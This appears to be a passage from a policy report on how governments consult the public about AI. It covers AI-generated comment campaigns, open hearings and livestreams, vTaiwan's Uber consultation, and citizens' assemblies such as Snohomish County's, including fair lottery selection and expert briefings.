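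*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) sensibly proposes that agencies count form letters as a sign of how much the public cares but not as independent technical evidence, and that they flag near-duplicates that a single organisation has generated with AI. The count is an imperfect measure of public concern, though, because it also depends on how many people are on the organiser's mailing list.

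AI also makes such campaigns harder to spot. Tran and colleagues flagged pairs of comments whose wording was more than 90 per cent alike, but a language model can easily express one argument in thousands of different ways. Small consultations are especially vulnerable, since one person with a chatbot could have doubled Colombia's 73 responses in an afternoon.

In the best-known recent case, the board of Southern California's air quality agency voted 7–5 in June 2025 against new fees on gas furnaces and water heaters, after the agency received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that agency staff wrote to a small sample of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three knew nothing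 about the comments sent in their names.

That is alarming, but the evidence doesn't fully support the headline. It is unclear how the campaign used AI, and CiviClick denies fabricating messages or sending any without consent. Five replies are too few to show how many of the 20,000 comments were false. The board had other reasons to hesitate, since almost 40 local governments opposed the rules and a federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge. State lawmakers asked for an official investigation in March 2026, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026). An agency that gives weight to the number of comments should at least check with a random sample of senders before it votes, and follow up until most have replied.

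Many people will use chatbots honestly, to understand a proposal or improve their writing, but they may also let the chatbot choose their argument. Spangher and colleagues asked language models for feedback on proposed US rules and found that only 18 to 30 per cent of it matched points that human commenters had made. The feedback was general, with few citations and no basis in personal experience. Most models' feedback agreed most often with government and industry commenters and least often with labour unions. If people submit such answers as their own, officials will receive many bland comments that lean towards views the officials already hold.

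### What written calls are good for

Written calls are mainly for gathering arguments and facts, and self-selection matters much less for that purpose. One good submission can justify a call, for example if a hospital engineer points out that a draft AI rule would accidentally ban a safe heart monitor. The ministry then needs to know whether she is right, regardless of how many people agree with her.

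US agencies seem to use comments in this way. Spangher and colleagues assembled 42.3 million comments on all kinds of federal regulation and estimate that about 30 per cent of commenters bring specialised knowledge. Among comments they matched to provisions that agencies later modified, the agency had adopted the commenter's wording in 11 per cent of cases and made the point in its own words in another 12 per cent. For newly added provisions, the figures were 26 and 32 per cent. AI models did the matching and labelling. The percentages exclude comments on provisions that stayed the same, so they overstate the chance that a typical comment changes anything. Tran and colleagues cite a less encouraging study by Love of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

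Tran and colleagues examined the 2,664 comments left after removing duplicates and very short submissions. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Citations are only a rough measure of evidence, since a company can describe how its own product works without citing anyone. The researchers also could not tell whether regulators acted on what they read. Still, the result suggests that an open call brings in evidence that officials would miss if they spoke only to industry.

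This defence of written calls is incomplete, because people who hold important facts may not submit them. Someone who lost a job offer because of a faulty AI screening tool may not know that the tool existed, let alone that a ministry wants to hear about it. Companies can withhold damaging information. IFP found that the developers of the most advanced models tended to avoid discussing evidence of risks in their Action Plan submissions. For AI safety policy, a government therefore needs to put specific questions to those companies as well as publish an open call, and perhaps require answers by law.

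A modest call for comment in California suited its purpose. In March 2025, a working group published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which concerns the most advanced AI models, and asked a wide range of experts for comments. It received just over 60 submissions, with at least a quarter each from academia, business and civil society. In the final version, the group summarised the criticisms and explained how it had incorporated the feedback.

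## Running open meetings and livestreams

People who send written comments rarely learn what officials think of those comments until the policy is published. At an open meeting, they can ask a minister a question and get an answer straight away, and everyone else in the room or watching online can hear it too. Governments use four main formats, though they apply the names loosely.

| Format | Who does most of the talking | What the public can do | Main weakness |
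|---|---|---|---|
| Town hall | Officials, then members of the audience | Attend or watch, and try to ask a question | Few people get the microphone |
| Roundtable | Invited organisations and experts | Often nothing, unless the organisers stream it | Officials control the guest list |
| Listening session | Residents, often at small tables | Attend and speak | Outsiders depend on the organisers' notes |
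| Parliamentary hearing | Invited witnesses, answering legislators | Attend or watch | The audience cannot ask questions |

Attendance figures can overstate participation in a meeting because they include people who only watch. Suppose 345 people join a 90-minute online town hall. If officials speak for the first half hour and each question and answer then takes three minutes, only 20 people, fewer than 6 per cent of those present, get to speak. The others may learn something and hear the minister make a promise, but the ministry does not find out what they think.

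### Choices to make before going on air

The guest list at a roundtable or hearing largely determines which arguments people hear. Organisers can let each side choose its own speaker, give the speakers equal time, and publish who came and who declined.

Next, organisers decide what to broadcast. Plenary sessions are easy to stream because only one person speaks at a time, and they include the official statements that people will later want to check. Streaming small-table conversations can discourage people from speaking openly. A nurse, for example, might tell five strangers about an AI tool's mistake at her hospital but keep quiet if her employer could be watching. It usually makes sense to stream the presentations and questions, keep the table conversations off air, and ask each table to approve a written note of its discussion.

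Outsiders should be able to check how viewers' questions are chosen. A press officer who picks them from a chat window will be tempted to skip the awkward ones. Letting viewers vote avoids that problem but favours whichever campaign group tells its members to log on. A moderator from outside the ministry could merge similar questions, ask the most popular and draw a few others at random. If the ministry then publishes every question, with written answers to those it had no time for, people can see what it avoided.

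The last choice is what to keep online afterwards. A transcript is more useful than video alone, because few people will search two hours of footage for one sentence. UK parliamentary committees publish both. At the start of the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024), the chair told the minister that the session was live and that he could make minor corrections to the transcript. Other committees release an uncorrected version first, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights did for *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). Committees also number the questions, so anyone quoting the three ministers who answered questions 195 to 237 in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) can point to the exact exchange.

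### vTaiwan's method and the Uber meeting

The best-known model for combining online consultation with a public meeting is vTaiwan, which the Taiwanese government and a network of volunteer programmers called g0v started in 2014. Hung (2020) describes four stages:

1. Organisers gather the facts, identify who has a stake in the issue and translate legal terms into everyday language.
2. Participants write and vote on statements online, using opinion-mapping software called Polis. A statement counts as consensus if the majority group and at least half of the minority group accept it. If the groups make up 60 and 40 per cent of participants, that means 80 per cent overall.
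3. Officials, experts and active online participants discuss concrete proposals at a public meeting. The organisers livestream and transcribe it, and viewers can send in questions.
4. Officials turn the proposals into a draft law or regulation for the government to approve.

The process could also protect people who had reason to fear publicity. When vTaiwan discussed the sharing of intimate images without consent, victims could take part anonymously.

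Its most famous case concerned Uber, whose UberX service let people carry paying passengers in their own cars without a taxi licence. About 3,000 people took part in a four-week online survey in summer 2015, according to Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*. The results helped set the agenda for a livestreamed meeting on 27 August.

The meeting's transcript is still public on archive.tw (2015). The few dozen people in the room included a cabinet minister, transport, tax and commerce officials, three transport academics, Uber's managers, a large taxi company, the head of a Taipei taxi association and several people from the online discussion. Audrey Tang, a programmer who later became Taiwan's digital minister, opened with the survey results and admitted that some of the six joint recommendations contradicted each other. The transport ministry spoke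 for 15 minutes, so Tang gave Uber 15 minutes too. Nearly an hour of open discussion followed, in which speakers also addressed online comments.

Some questions were tougher than officials or companies usually face at a town hall. One participant asked the transport ministry how it had decided within weeks, in 2014, to treat Uber as a taxi business. An official conceded that the ministry had done more to determine Uber's legal status than to investigate the company. Another participant asked which insurer provided the NT$20 million of coverage that Uber had just advertised in its slides. Uber's representatives described a global backup policy but could not name the insurer. The questioner lost patience, and a moderator said that this was not a debate and Uber did not have to answer immediately. Later in the meeting, Uber promised to show the policy to the minister's office.

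That exchange supports both sides of the argument about publicity. The company made a commitment that it might have avoided in private, but the public still didn't get to see the policy, and the discussion had turned into a fight. Viewers' concerns also sometimes went unanswered. When someone relayed online complaints that taxi fleets exploit their drivers, the taxi company talked about receipts, taxes and unfair competition instead.

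Just under a hundred people were watching when the meeting began. Tang later counted 1,875 who "attended", nearly all of whom must have watched online. The survey therefore had more participants than the meeting had viewers, and only a small fraction of those viewers could have influenced the discussion.

### How far vTaiwan bound the government

The meeting had no power to decide anything. Near the end, participants heard that they were still at "stage zero", the collection of opinions. According to vTaiwan's poll page, the organisers would ask the transport ministry to respond before deciding whether to begin another stage.

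Even so, the government acted on much of what the process produced. Shareable reports that Uber agreed to encourage its drivers to get professional licences and register as taxi operators, while the taxi association said it was willing to work with Uber on terms acceptable to both. In May 2016 the government agreed to ratify the points of consensus. It dropped the rule that taxis must be yellow and allowed app-based taxis as long as they didn't undercut ordinary fares. According to Hung, it adopted most of the recommendations, including a rule that app-based taxis could pick up only passengers who had booked through the app.

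The conflict continued. Fortune (2016) reported in November that Taiwanese authorities had ordered Uber to pay back taxes and still rejected its claim to be a technology platform rather than a transport company. In 2019 drivers protested against proposed rules requiring rental cars to return to the garage after each trip. An article in the Taipei Times (2019) said the rules' unstated purpose was to exclude Uber. That April, an Uber executive complained to Tang that the legal category for app-based taxis ruled out flexible pricing and capped the number of licences, according to a transcript on SayIt (2019). Tang replied that the category did allow surge pricing because of the 2015 consultation.

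vTaiwan enabled more than 200,000 people to take part in work on 26 pieces of national legislation, according to Noveck, in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* She quotes its co-creator Jason Hsu, a former legislator, who said that the government had used it for no major decision since 2018. Hsu blamed the lack of any obligation to adopt its recommendations, which meant that legislators "don't take it seriously". Tang offered another explanation in a conversation on archive.tw: vTaiwan relied on grassroots volunteers, who met less often during the pandemic, while Join, the government's own participation platform, remained very active. By 2025 volunteers ran vTaiwan without direct government support, according to a case study quoted on Scrapbox (2025), a note-sharing site.

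The two explanations are compatible, but Hsu's fits the timing better, since the decline he describes began before the pandemic. Officials could also choose which issues to bring. In 2020 Hung complained that the interior ministry was preparing a new electronic identity card without a formal public dialogue, although the card would affect nearly every citizen. A government that wants to copy vTaiwan should therefore commit in advance to using the process for certain kinds of decisions and to responding to the results by a set date.

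The method also suits only some subjects. Participants in the Uber meeting heard that vTaiwan took up an issue only if most of the people with a stake in it were online. That rule was reasonable for a ride-hailing app but would be a poor basis for consulting on AI in welfare or elderly care. When Taiwan held a citizens' assembly on AI in 2024, it chose participants by lottery.

### Town halls and listening sessions on AI

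Australia's 2023 consultation on responsible AI included a virtual town hall with 345 participants, three roundtables with the minister (64 participants), four other roundtables in person (59) and four online (81), according to Aaronson and Moreno. The total attendance of 549 slightly exceeded the 510 written submissions, although some people may have attended more than one event or also made a submission.

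The government published most of the written submissions but no details of who took part in the live events. Outsiders can read what a company submitted, but they can't tell whether it also attended one of the minister's three roundtables, which had about 21 participants each. Publishing a list of the organisations that took part would have solved most of this problem without identifying any private individual.

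The Canadian province of Manitoba opened a consultation on AI and privacy in March 2026 (Singh, 2026, *Manitoba launches consultations on AI regulation*) and added "public listening sessions" in August. The technology minister, Mike Moroz, wanted "to hear from everyone" (Sanders, 2026, *Province to hold public consultation in Brandon on digital security, AI*). About two dozen people came to the first session, in Brandon, and about 50 to the second, in Winnipeg.

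Participants in Brandon talked at small tables. *AI fears voiced during public consultation in Brandon* (Lambert, 2026) reports worries about cybercriminals, tracking and the growing role of AI in people's lives. In Winnipeg, a teacher asked for more resources to help students think critically about AI, and a researcher wanted companies to write terms of service that people can understand. *Meeting shines spotlight on internet safety* (Macintosh, 2026) describes a crowd of information technology specialists, researchers and retirees, who were not representative of Manitoba's population.

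The sessions were supposed to inform regulations under a new law on AI and cybersecurity in public bodies, but much of the Winnipeg discussion was about technology companies. One person asked how "little Manitoba" could hold them to account, and Moroz answered that the province would start with the public sector. He learned what was bothering people, but many of their suggestions fell outside the rules he was about to write.

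The organisers told the Winnipeg audience that nobody was recording the event, in keeping with its cybersecurity theme. This may have helped people speak freely. Moroz said the Brandon session had reinforced his belief that residents want reassurance, but without a recording or transcript nobody else can judge whether that was the main message. The province hired the consulting firm KPMG to collect the feedback and write a report. Moroz hoped to start introducing regulations in early autumn, so the report had little time to change them. Publishing anonymous notes from each session would have protected the speakers and still allowed others to check the summary.

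Alberta, another Canadian province, also held meetings that summer. Its technology ministry held three town halls in person and one online about AI data centres. According to the Government of Alberta's *AI data centre engagement*, participants doubted whether the province should want these projects and whether it could regulate them. The minister responded with four assurances. The ministry deserves credit for publishing the doubts, although it had advertised the meetings partly as a chance to learn about "Alberta's unique approach".

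### A public hearing in London and closed forums in Washington

A parliamentary hearing gives the audience less of a role, but the questioning can be much more searching. On 22 September 2026 the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its letters inviting Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to a session on AI security. Its announcement, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), also listed possible questions, such as whether the law should require safety testing before a model's release. The companies had three weeks to prepare, which gave them time to rehearse but also made it harder for a witness to claim ignorance.

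The session took place on 13 October. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's programme, *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), shows that members met privately at 1.15 pm and in public from 2 pm. They questioned three panels, scheduled to start an hour apart. The first consisted of Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, both formerly of OpenAI, and two other AI researchers. Representatives of the four companies made up the second, and the third included the head of the government's AI Security Institute and two senior civil servants.

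Kokotajlo told the MPs that the industry's tolerance of risk was "catastrophically high" (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). He said he had felt pressure to soften his public statements while at OpenAI, and that some internal research and forecasts had not been allowed outside the company. Adler described resistance within OpenAI to calling its technology dangerous, but acknowledged that the culture may have changed since he left in late 2024.

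The order of the panels mattered because the MPs could put these allegations to the companies straight away, with the public watching. The choice of company witnesses was less helpful, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all sent policy executives, who may not know how their colleagues test a model or why someone withheld particular research. A committee that wants those facts should ask for the head of safety testing as well.

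The day after the hearing, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), in which it linked to the recording and promised a transcript but gave no viewing figures. Its chair, Liam Byrne, said that officials had admitted the government had still not decided how or when to act. The public could not ask questions at the hearing, but the committee promised to call for written evidence on particular subjects as the inquiry continued.

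The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in the UK's rules on AI safety, including insufficient protection for whistleblowers. The report cites oral evidence by question number, so readers can check what the witnesses said. The committee cannot make the government adopt its recommendations, but it says it will track them.

The US Senate, by contrast, shut the press and public out of its nine "AI Insight Forums", held between September and December 2023. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, organised them with three colleagues from both parties. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman attended the first, along with trade union and civil rights leaders. Senators could listen but had to put their questions in writing. Schumer hoped privacy would encourage candour, while Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to technology billionaires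 talking to senators in private.

After the first forum, Schumer told reporters that everyone had raised a hand when he asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI. The forum was closed, so the public couldn't verify this, and the question was too broad to show which rules the executives would accept. His office published participants' written statements, but these don't show who changed position under questioning. National security was a weak reason for closing the forums, because senators had already held a separate classified briefing on AI that July.

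### Whether an audience improves the discussion

The Commons hearing illustrates the case for holding meetings in public. Officials made an admission that people can hold them to, and supporters and critics of regulation can argue from the same transcript. The hearing also reached people far from Westminster through reports such as Smith's (2026) *AI giants face UK parliament over safety and regulation*, for the Singaporean broadcaster CNA.

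In *Behind Closed Doors* (2004), the political theorist Simone Chambers warns that people addressing a large audience may flatter it and fall back on shallow arguments with broad appeal. But people can more easily appeal to narrow private interests behind closed doors, so she does not conclude that secrecy is better.

The political scientist David Stasavage found a similar dilemma using a mathematical model in *Polarization and Publicity* (2007). Representatives who know that their supporters are watching may stick to a position to prove their loyalty, even when they have private information that points the other way. For example, a union official might think that some AI monitoring of warehouse workers would prevent accidents. In private she might accept it with safeguards, but on a livestream she might demand a ban, and the ministry would never learn that a compromise was possible. However,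 private meetings in Stasavage's model make it harder for the public to spot a representative who doesn't share its interests.

The choice between public and private discussion therefore depends mainly on whether posturing or hidden self-interest is the bigger risk. When an AI company lobbies over rules that could cost it billions, self-interest is the bigger risk, and the discussion should generally be public. Posturing is the bigger risk when unions, employers and officials are looking for a compromise that none of them has yet cleared with their members.

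Some of the best evidence on how publicity changes discussion comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Its staff recorded the meetings to help write the minutes, but most members believed that no lasting record existed. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, acknowledged that the central bank had kept transcripts. It then agreed to publish them after a five-year delay, so members now knew that outsiders would eventually read what they said.

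Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used this as a natural experiment in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018). They used software to identify the topics of each speech in transcripts from Greenspan's time as chairman, 1987 to 2006. A simple comparison of meetings before and after 1993 could have picked up the effects of other changes, such as those in the economy, so they examined whether newer members changed more than long-serving ones, since newcomers have more of a reputation to build.

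They found both benefits and drawbacks. In discussions of the economy, newer members covered more topics and cited more figures after the change, which suggests that they prepared better. In the debate about where to set interest rates, they joined in less and kept closer to the subjects Greenspan raised. The researchers also measured how far each member's topics influenced what colleagues later discussed. By this measure newer members gained influence, so the benefit of better preparation seems to have outweighed the harm from conformity. The study doesn't establish that the committee made better decisions.

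These results carry over only partly to meetings on AI policy. The committee's members were experts who met regularly and had to reach a decision together, while most people at a town hall never meet again and have no decision to make. A livestream also exposes speakers far more than a transcript released five years later, because an embarrassing clip can be on social media within minutes, so posturing is probably a greater danger on a livestream. The closest parallel is a standing advisory body such as Canada's new National Council on Artificial Intelligence. Publishing its transcripts might lead members to prepare more thoroughly but make newer ones slower to challenge the chair. The delay would have to be months rather than years, because the public needs to see the advice while the policy can still change.

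### What witnesses should not say on air

Some facts about AI safety would be dangerous to broadcast. If a tester has found a way to make a model give instructions for a biological weapon, describing the method in a livestreamed hearing would help anyone who wants to copy it. The same applies to an unrepaired flaw that AI has discovered in hospital software. A witness can still explain in public how serious the problem is, how many models have it and whether the company has fixed it.

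Company secrets are harder to judge. A developer may have good reasons to hide how it protects a model from theft, or what an unreleased product can do, but it may also use confidentiality to hide a bad test result. Former employees may have signed agreements that stop them from discussing what they saw.

Combining public and closed sessions can deal with most of these problems. The committee questions witnesses in public about risks, company policies and what the law should require, then hears the sensitive details in a closed session. Afterwards it publishes who attended, what they discussed, why it closed the session and a summary of the conclusions. It can release the closed session's transcript once the danger has passed, for example after engineers have fixed a flaw that witnesses described.

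When the UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, appeared before senior MPs on 30 November 2026, he gave a useful example of what officials can disclose. He read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, and he promised to publish the letter that afternoon. In the passages he read out, the institute also stressed that it was highly uncertain. The passages contained nothing that would help an attacker, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

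At the same hearing, Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. The redactions may have been justified, but readers cannot tell, because Anthropic itself decided what to remove. It would be better if the company proposed redactions and a regulator or parliamentary official who had read the full text approved them.

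## Choosing citizens by lottery and briefing them

A lottery can bring in people who would never attend a hearing about AI or answer a ministry's questionnaire. Many will know little about the subject, so organisers have to brief them, and whoever controls the briefing can influence what they recommend.

Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls share most of their steps:

1. Organisers send invitations to a large random sample of residents.
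2. People who are willing to take part reply with details such as their age and sex.
3. Organisers choose participants from these volunteers by lottery, usually with quotas.
4. They offer payment and practical help, such as childcare.
5. Participants read briefing papers and hear expert witnesses.
6. They talk in small groups with a facilitator and agree on questions for the experts.
7. Assembly members draft recommendations and vote on them. In a deliberative poll, participants repeat the opening survey instead.

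One advantage of deliberative polls is that the organisers survey the whole sample before inviting anyone to the event, so they can check whether the people who attend held different views from those who stay at home.

### Snohomish County: 15,000 letters and 29 votes

Snohomish County, in Washington State, went through these steps in spring 2026. Its council had voted 3–1 in July 2025 to use a "civic assembly", a common American name for a citizens' assembly, to help write rules for AI in county government, according to the Everett Herald editorial *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026). Weeks after the vote, two public broadcasters reported that officials in two Washington cities were using chatbots to write speeches, policy documents and replies to residents.

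Snohomish County, with about 870,000 residents, is the largest US jurisdiction to have held such an assembly, according to *Assembling in the Age of AI*, an event notice from the think tank New America. The organisers also call it the first assembly on AI, but Taiwan held one in 2024, so it is at most the first in the United States. As a local government, the county can decide which AI tools its own staff use, but it has no say in how developers test their most capable models.

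Civic Genius, the non-profit programme that ran the assembly, posted 15,000 letters to people on the voter file and tax records. It also delivered about 250 by hand to social service organisations and care providers, according to Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public*. The hand-delivered letters mattered because someone who rents a room and isn't registered to vote may be on neither list.

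The organisers selected 40 residents, of whom 32 came on the first day and 29 stayed to vote. New America's notice describes 40 people deliberating, but that was the number selected. Losing more than a quarter of the panel could make it unrepresentative despite the quotas. If most of those who dropped out worked weekend shifts, for example, the remaining 29 would no longer match the county. Organisers can show whether the mix changed by publishing the group's make-up at the start and at the end.

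Members received $500 each for about 40 hours over three weekends, or $12.50 an hour, well below the state's minimum wage. Civic Genius also provided childcare, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), the fullest account of the assembly, written by a reporter who also spoke there. This support makes it easier for parents and people on low incomes to attend, but it doesn't help people who can't get weekends off work. Five foundations paid for the assembly. Payments to the 40 members would account for only $20,000 of the total cost, which neither the foundations nor the organisers seem to have published.

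### Quotas and a fair lottery

Suppose 1,000 people volunteer for an assembly with 100 seats, and 100 of the volunteers are under 30. If a fifth of the population is under 30, a simple lottery would give young people about 10 seats, when their proportional share is 20. A quota of 20 corrects this, but each young volunteer then has a 20 per cent chance of selection (20 seats for 100 people), while everyone else has about 9 per cent (80 seats for 900). Organisers who want the assembly to resemble the population must give volunteers unequal chances of selection, unless every group volunteers at the same rate.

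Overlapping quotas make the problem harder. Suppose a two-person assembly needs one man and one woman, and also one person from the city and one from the countryside. The volunteers are ten city men, ten rural women, one rural man and one city woman. A valid pair is either a city man with a rural woman (100 possible pairs) or the only rural man with the only city woman. If organisers choose one of these 101 pairs at random, the rural man has about a 1 per cent chance of being selected, while each city man has a chance of nearly 10 per cent.

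They could do better by giving the unusual pair a 1 in 11 chance and otherwise drawing one city man and one rural woman at random. All 22 volunteers would then have the same 1 in 11 chance of being chosen, and any pair drawn would still meet the quotas.

Flanigan and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, published in Nature, solved the general problem. Their algorithm works with whole panels instead of filling one seat at a time. It finds panels that meet every quota and assigns each panel *P* a probability *λ*(*P*). The chance that volunteer *i* will serve is the sum of the probabilities of all the panels that include that person:

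*p*(*i*) = Σ *λ*(*P*), over every panel *P* that contains *i*.

The algorithm sets each panel's probability to make the smallest *p*(*i*) as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. It then draws one panel according to those probabilities. The volunteers' chances are as equal as the quotas allow, which may still be quite unequal. In the example with 1,000 volunteers, the algorithm would give the same chances of 20 and 9 per cent.

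Earlier software filled seats one by one, starting with the groups that were hardest to fill. This could also meet the quotas, but it left some people almost no chance of selection because of their combination of characteristics. Flanigan and colleagues tested both approaches on data from ten real assemblies and found that their new method gave volunteers much more equal chances. Organisers had already used it to select more than 40 assemblies by the time the paper came out.

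Civic Genius used software called Panel to draw the members of the Snohomish County assembly, and the group reflected the county's mix of ages, genders, races and places of residence, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*.

Organisers must also decide which population the group should resemble. That is easy for a county's services but much harder for an AI model trained on data from millions of people. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes "consent assemblies", in which randomly chosen people decide on behalf of everyone affected whether a company may use their data, and on what conditions. The proposal is a design exercise so far. For a large language model, the affected group might include almost everyone who has ever posted online, and no organiser has a list of those people to draw from.

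### What quotas leave out

Even a fair lottery can choose only from people who volunteered, so an assembly can have the right number of young people but too many who trust the government. Suppose that half of all under-30s trust the government, and that 3 per cent of this half accept the invitation but only 1 per cent of the other half do. Three-quarters of the young volunteers will then trust the government, and so will about 15 of the assembly's 20 young members, instead of the 10 who would match the population.

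Interest in the subject causes a similar bias. The Snohomish members included an elementary school behavioural specialist who was "very against AI" and a software engineer who used it every day. Their disagreement was useful, but both had more reason to give up three weekends than a resident who never thinks about AI.

Organisers can reduce this bias by asking volunteers about their trust in government and their attitude to AI, then setting quotas to match a representative survey. The quotas correct only for the attitudes organisers measure, and each extra quota makes volunteers' chances of selection less equal. A panel of 40 has room for only a few quotas. Even a perfect match would not settle whether so few people can speak for everyone else.

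### Who controls the briefing

The organisers usually choose the witnesses and write or commission the briefing papers. One safeguard is a balance panel, a group of people with opposing views who check the papers and the list of witnesses before the assembly meets. For an assembly on AI in policing, it might include a police technology manager, a civil liberties lawyer and a researcher who tests facial recognition. If the panel cannot agree on a passage, the paper should include both versions. The organisers still choose who sits on the panel, so members of the assembly should also be able to ask for witnesses who are not on the list.

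In Snohomish, Civic Genius guided the process and gathered the information itself. The assembly's question narrowed members' choices by assuming that the county should use AI. *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*, an announcement by the National Civic League, which Civic Genius belongs to, said members would consider how the county should use AI "to make services more effective and efficient". Civic Genius's director, Jillian Youngblood, told the Everett Herald that members "start with a blank page" and write whatever recommendations they want. However, one member, Hillary Moralez, said she had hoped to "basically just stop everything" but came to understand that this was "completely not an option".

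She may have changed her mind after hearing how useful AI translation could be, as deliberation is supposed to allow. But when the organisers' wording favours one answer, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a participant was persuaded or gave up objecting.

Separate groups "working with the same information" arrived at similar ideas, which Youngblood saw as evidence that the ideas had broad appeal. The shared information could equally explain the similarity. If every group hears the same three lectures on transparency, they will probably all recommend it. Organisers could test this by varying the order of speakers between groups, or by giving some groups an extra witness, and comparing the results.

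Exercises can steer people as much as lectures do. On the second weekend, members acted out scenes in what the facilitators called "civic theatre". In one, a 911 caller reported a heart attack to an AI phone system that failed to recognize the emergency. In fact, humans answer 911 calls in Snohomish, and an AI tool called Cora helps them decide what to ask. The scene may have helped members imagine how it feels to depend on a machine, but it also gave them a vivid argument against AI shortly before they began writing recommendations. Adding a second scene, in which AI translation let a caller who spoke no English get help in time, would have been fairer.

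Outside evaluators can spot such problems if they are independent. The National Civic League said that FIDE North America, a body that specialises in citizens' assemblies, would both advise on the design and evaluate the process. FIDE's staff presumably know what a good assembly looks like, but they would be assessing decisions they had helped to make.

### Witnesses with a stake in the answer

The Snohomish speakers included academics in law and technology, a city councillor who also worked for Dell Technologies, and Al Hleileh, chief executive of Civic Marketplace, a company in government purchasing. A former prime minister of Norway, who happened to be in town, described how governments in Europe handle AI.

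The members impressed Hleileh. They wanted to know whether a system could be wrong about a particular person even if it was accurate on average, what happens to residents' data when someone buys the vendor, and who is accountable when an algorithm influences a decision about a permit. He also said residents could see that AI could improve public services. This fits poorly with KNKX's report that some members arrived wanting the county not to use AI at all, though they may have thought it could improve services but wasn't worth the harm. Barrett and Greene, who quote him, wrote their article in partnership with his company and with its support.

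Excluding everyone with a financial interest would be a mistake, because AI companies hold much of the evidence that members need. Experts who seem independent may also have financial ties. A professor may receive research grants or free computing from an AI company, and a campaigner may depend on donors who want stricter rules.

Every witness should declare employers, shareholdings, consultancies and major funders, and members should see the declaration beside the witness's name before the talk. Disclosure alone is not enough, because members cannot tell how far to discount a claim they cannot check. It is better to have a company's engineer followed immediately by someone from outside the company who has tested its models, and to let members question them together. If a company will not release the evidence behind a claim, the facilitator should tell members.

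None of the speakers at the Snohomish assembly were county employees. The county executive kept them away to protect the independence of the process, although Nate Nehring, one of the two councillors behind the assembly, had recommended sending IT staff. Members received a list of the county's AI tools but could not question the people who used them. Some were shocked by how long the list was, and one asked why they were there if the county was already using AI.

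This went too far, because county managers could have answered factual questions in front of the whole group without sitting at the discussion tables, where they might defend their own purchases. One table suggested that the county should stop using any AI system with an error rate above 15 per cent, while others preferred about 5 per cent. To choose sensibly, participants needed to know what counts as an error for each tool and how often the staff it replaces or assists make mistakes. A 5 per cent error rate might be tolerable in a draft training video but unacceptable in an emergency call.

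### When experts disagree about severe AI risk

The most difficult dispute among AI experts is over how seriously to take the risk of a catastrophe. Some researchers think the most capable systems could escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon. Others consider those dangers remote, or worry that focusing on them distracts from harm AI is already doing. The Snohomish assembly could avoid this dispute because nobody expects a county's email assistant to cause a catastrophe, but a national assembly on AI safety policy would have to address it.

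Organisers often give each side one speaker and equal time. If 95 per cent of specialists hold one view and 5 per cent the other, equal time makes the field look evenly split. But leaving out the 5 per cent would be reckless if they are warning of a disaster and have good reasons. It helps to supplement the speakers with a survey of expert opinion and to tell members who was surveyed, because machine-learning researchers may answer differently from economists or security specialists.

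The survey should show the spread of answers as well as the average. If half the experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and the other half at 1 in 10, the average is about 1 in 20, though no expert gave that estimate.

Organisers also need to find out exactly where the witnesses disagree. Two researchers might accept the same test results but make different predictions about next year's models, or agree about the danger but disagree about whether licensing developers would reduce it. Before the assembly meets, every witness could answer the same written questions about what has happened, what they expect, how confident they are and what evidence would change their minds. Members could then question them about their actual disagreements.

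A facilitator can ask members which precautions they would support if the chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 or 1 in 10, so that they don't have to decide which expert's estimate is right. If most of them want outside testing of advanced models in all three cases, the government can treat that as a clear recommendation despite the scientific dispute. If they would accept a halt to development only at 1 in 10, the government should include that condition when it reports their support for a halt.

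One weakness of this method is that most people find small probabilities hard to compare, and a vivid story about a rogue AI may influence them more than any number. Facilitators can help by giving familiar comparisons and asking members to explain their choices to one another. Members should also be free to say that they don't know, or that they want a cautious rule now and a review in a year.

### From small groups to recommendations

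Eight facilitators ran the discussions in Snohomish, mostly at small tables whose membership changed. Members sometimes wrote down an idea and discussed it with one other person before raising it with the table, because some people dislike speaking in a larger group. Later, the members posted draft recommendations on the walls and added comments on sticky notes.

Facilitators also decide what counts as off-topic, which gives them real power. Jessica Rhodes, the member who was "very against AI", said they had been "very dismissive" when people raised the environmental effects of data centres. Youngblood replied that facilitators had to keep members focused on the question and on what the county controls directly. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and after some argument the facilitators agreed to include them as an appendix to the final report.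 That was a reasonable compromise, since readers could see what the full assembly had voted on and what some members thought the question should have covered.

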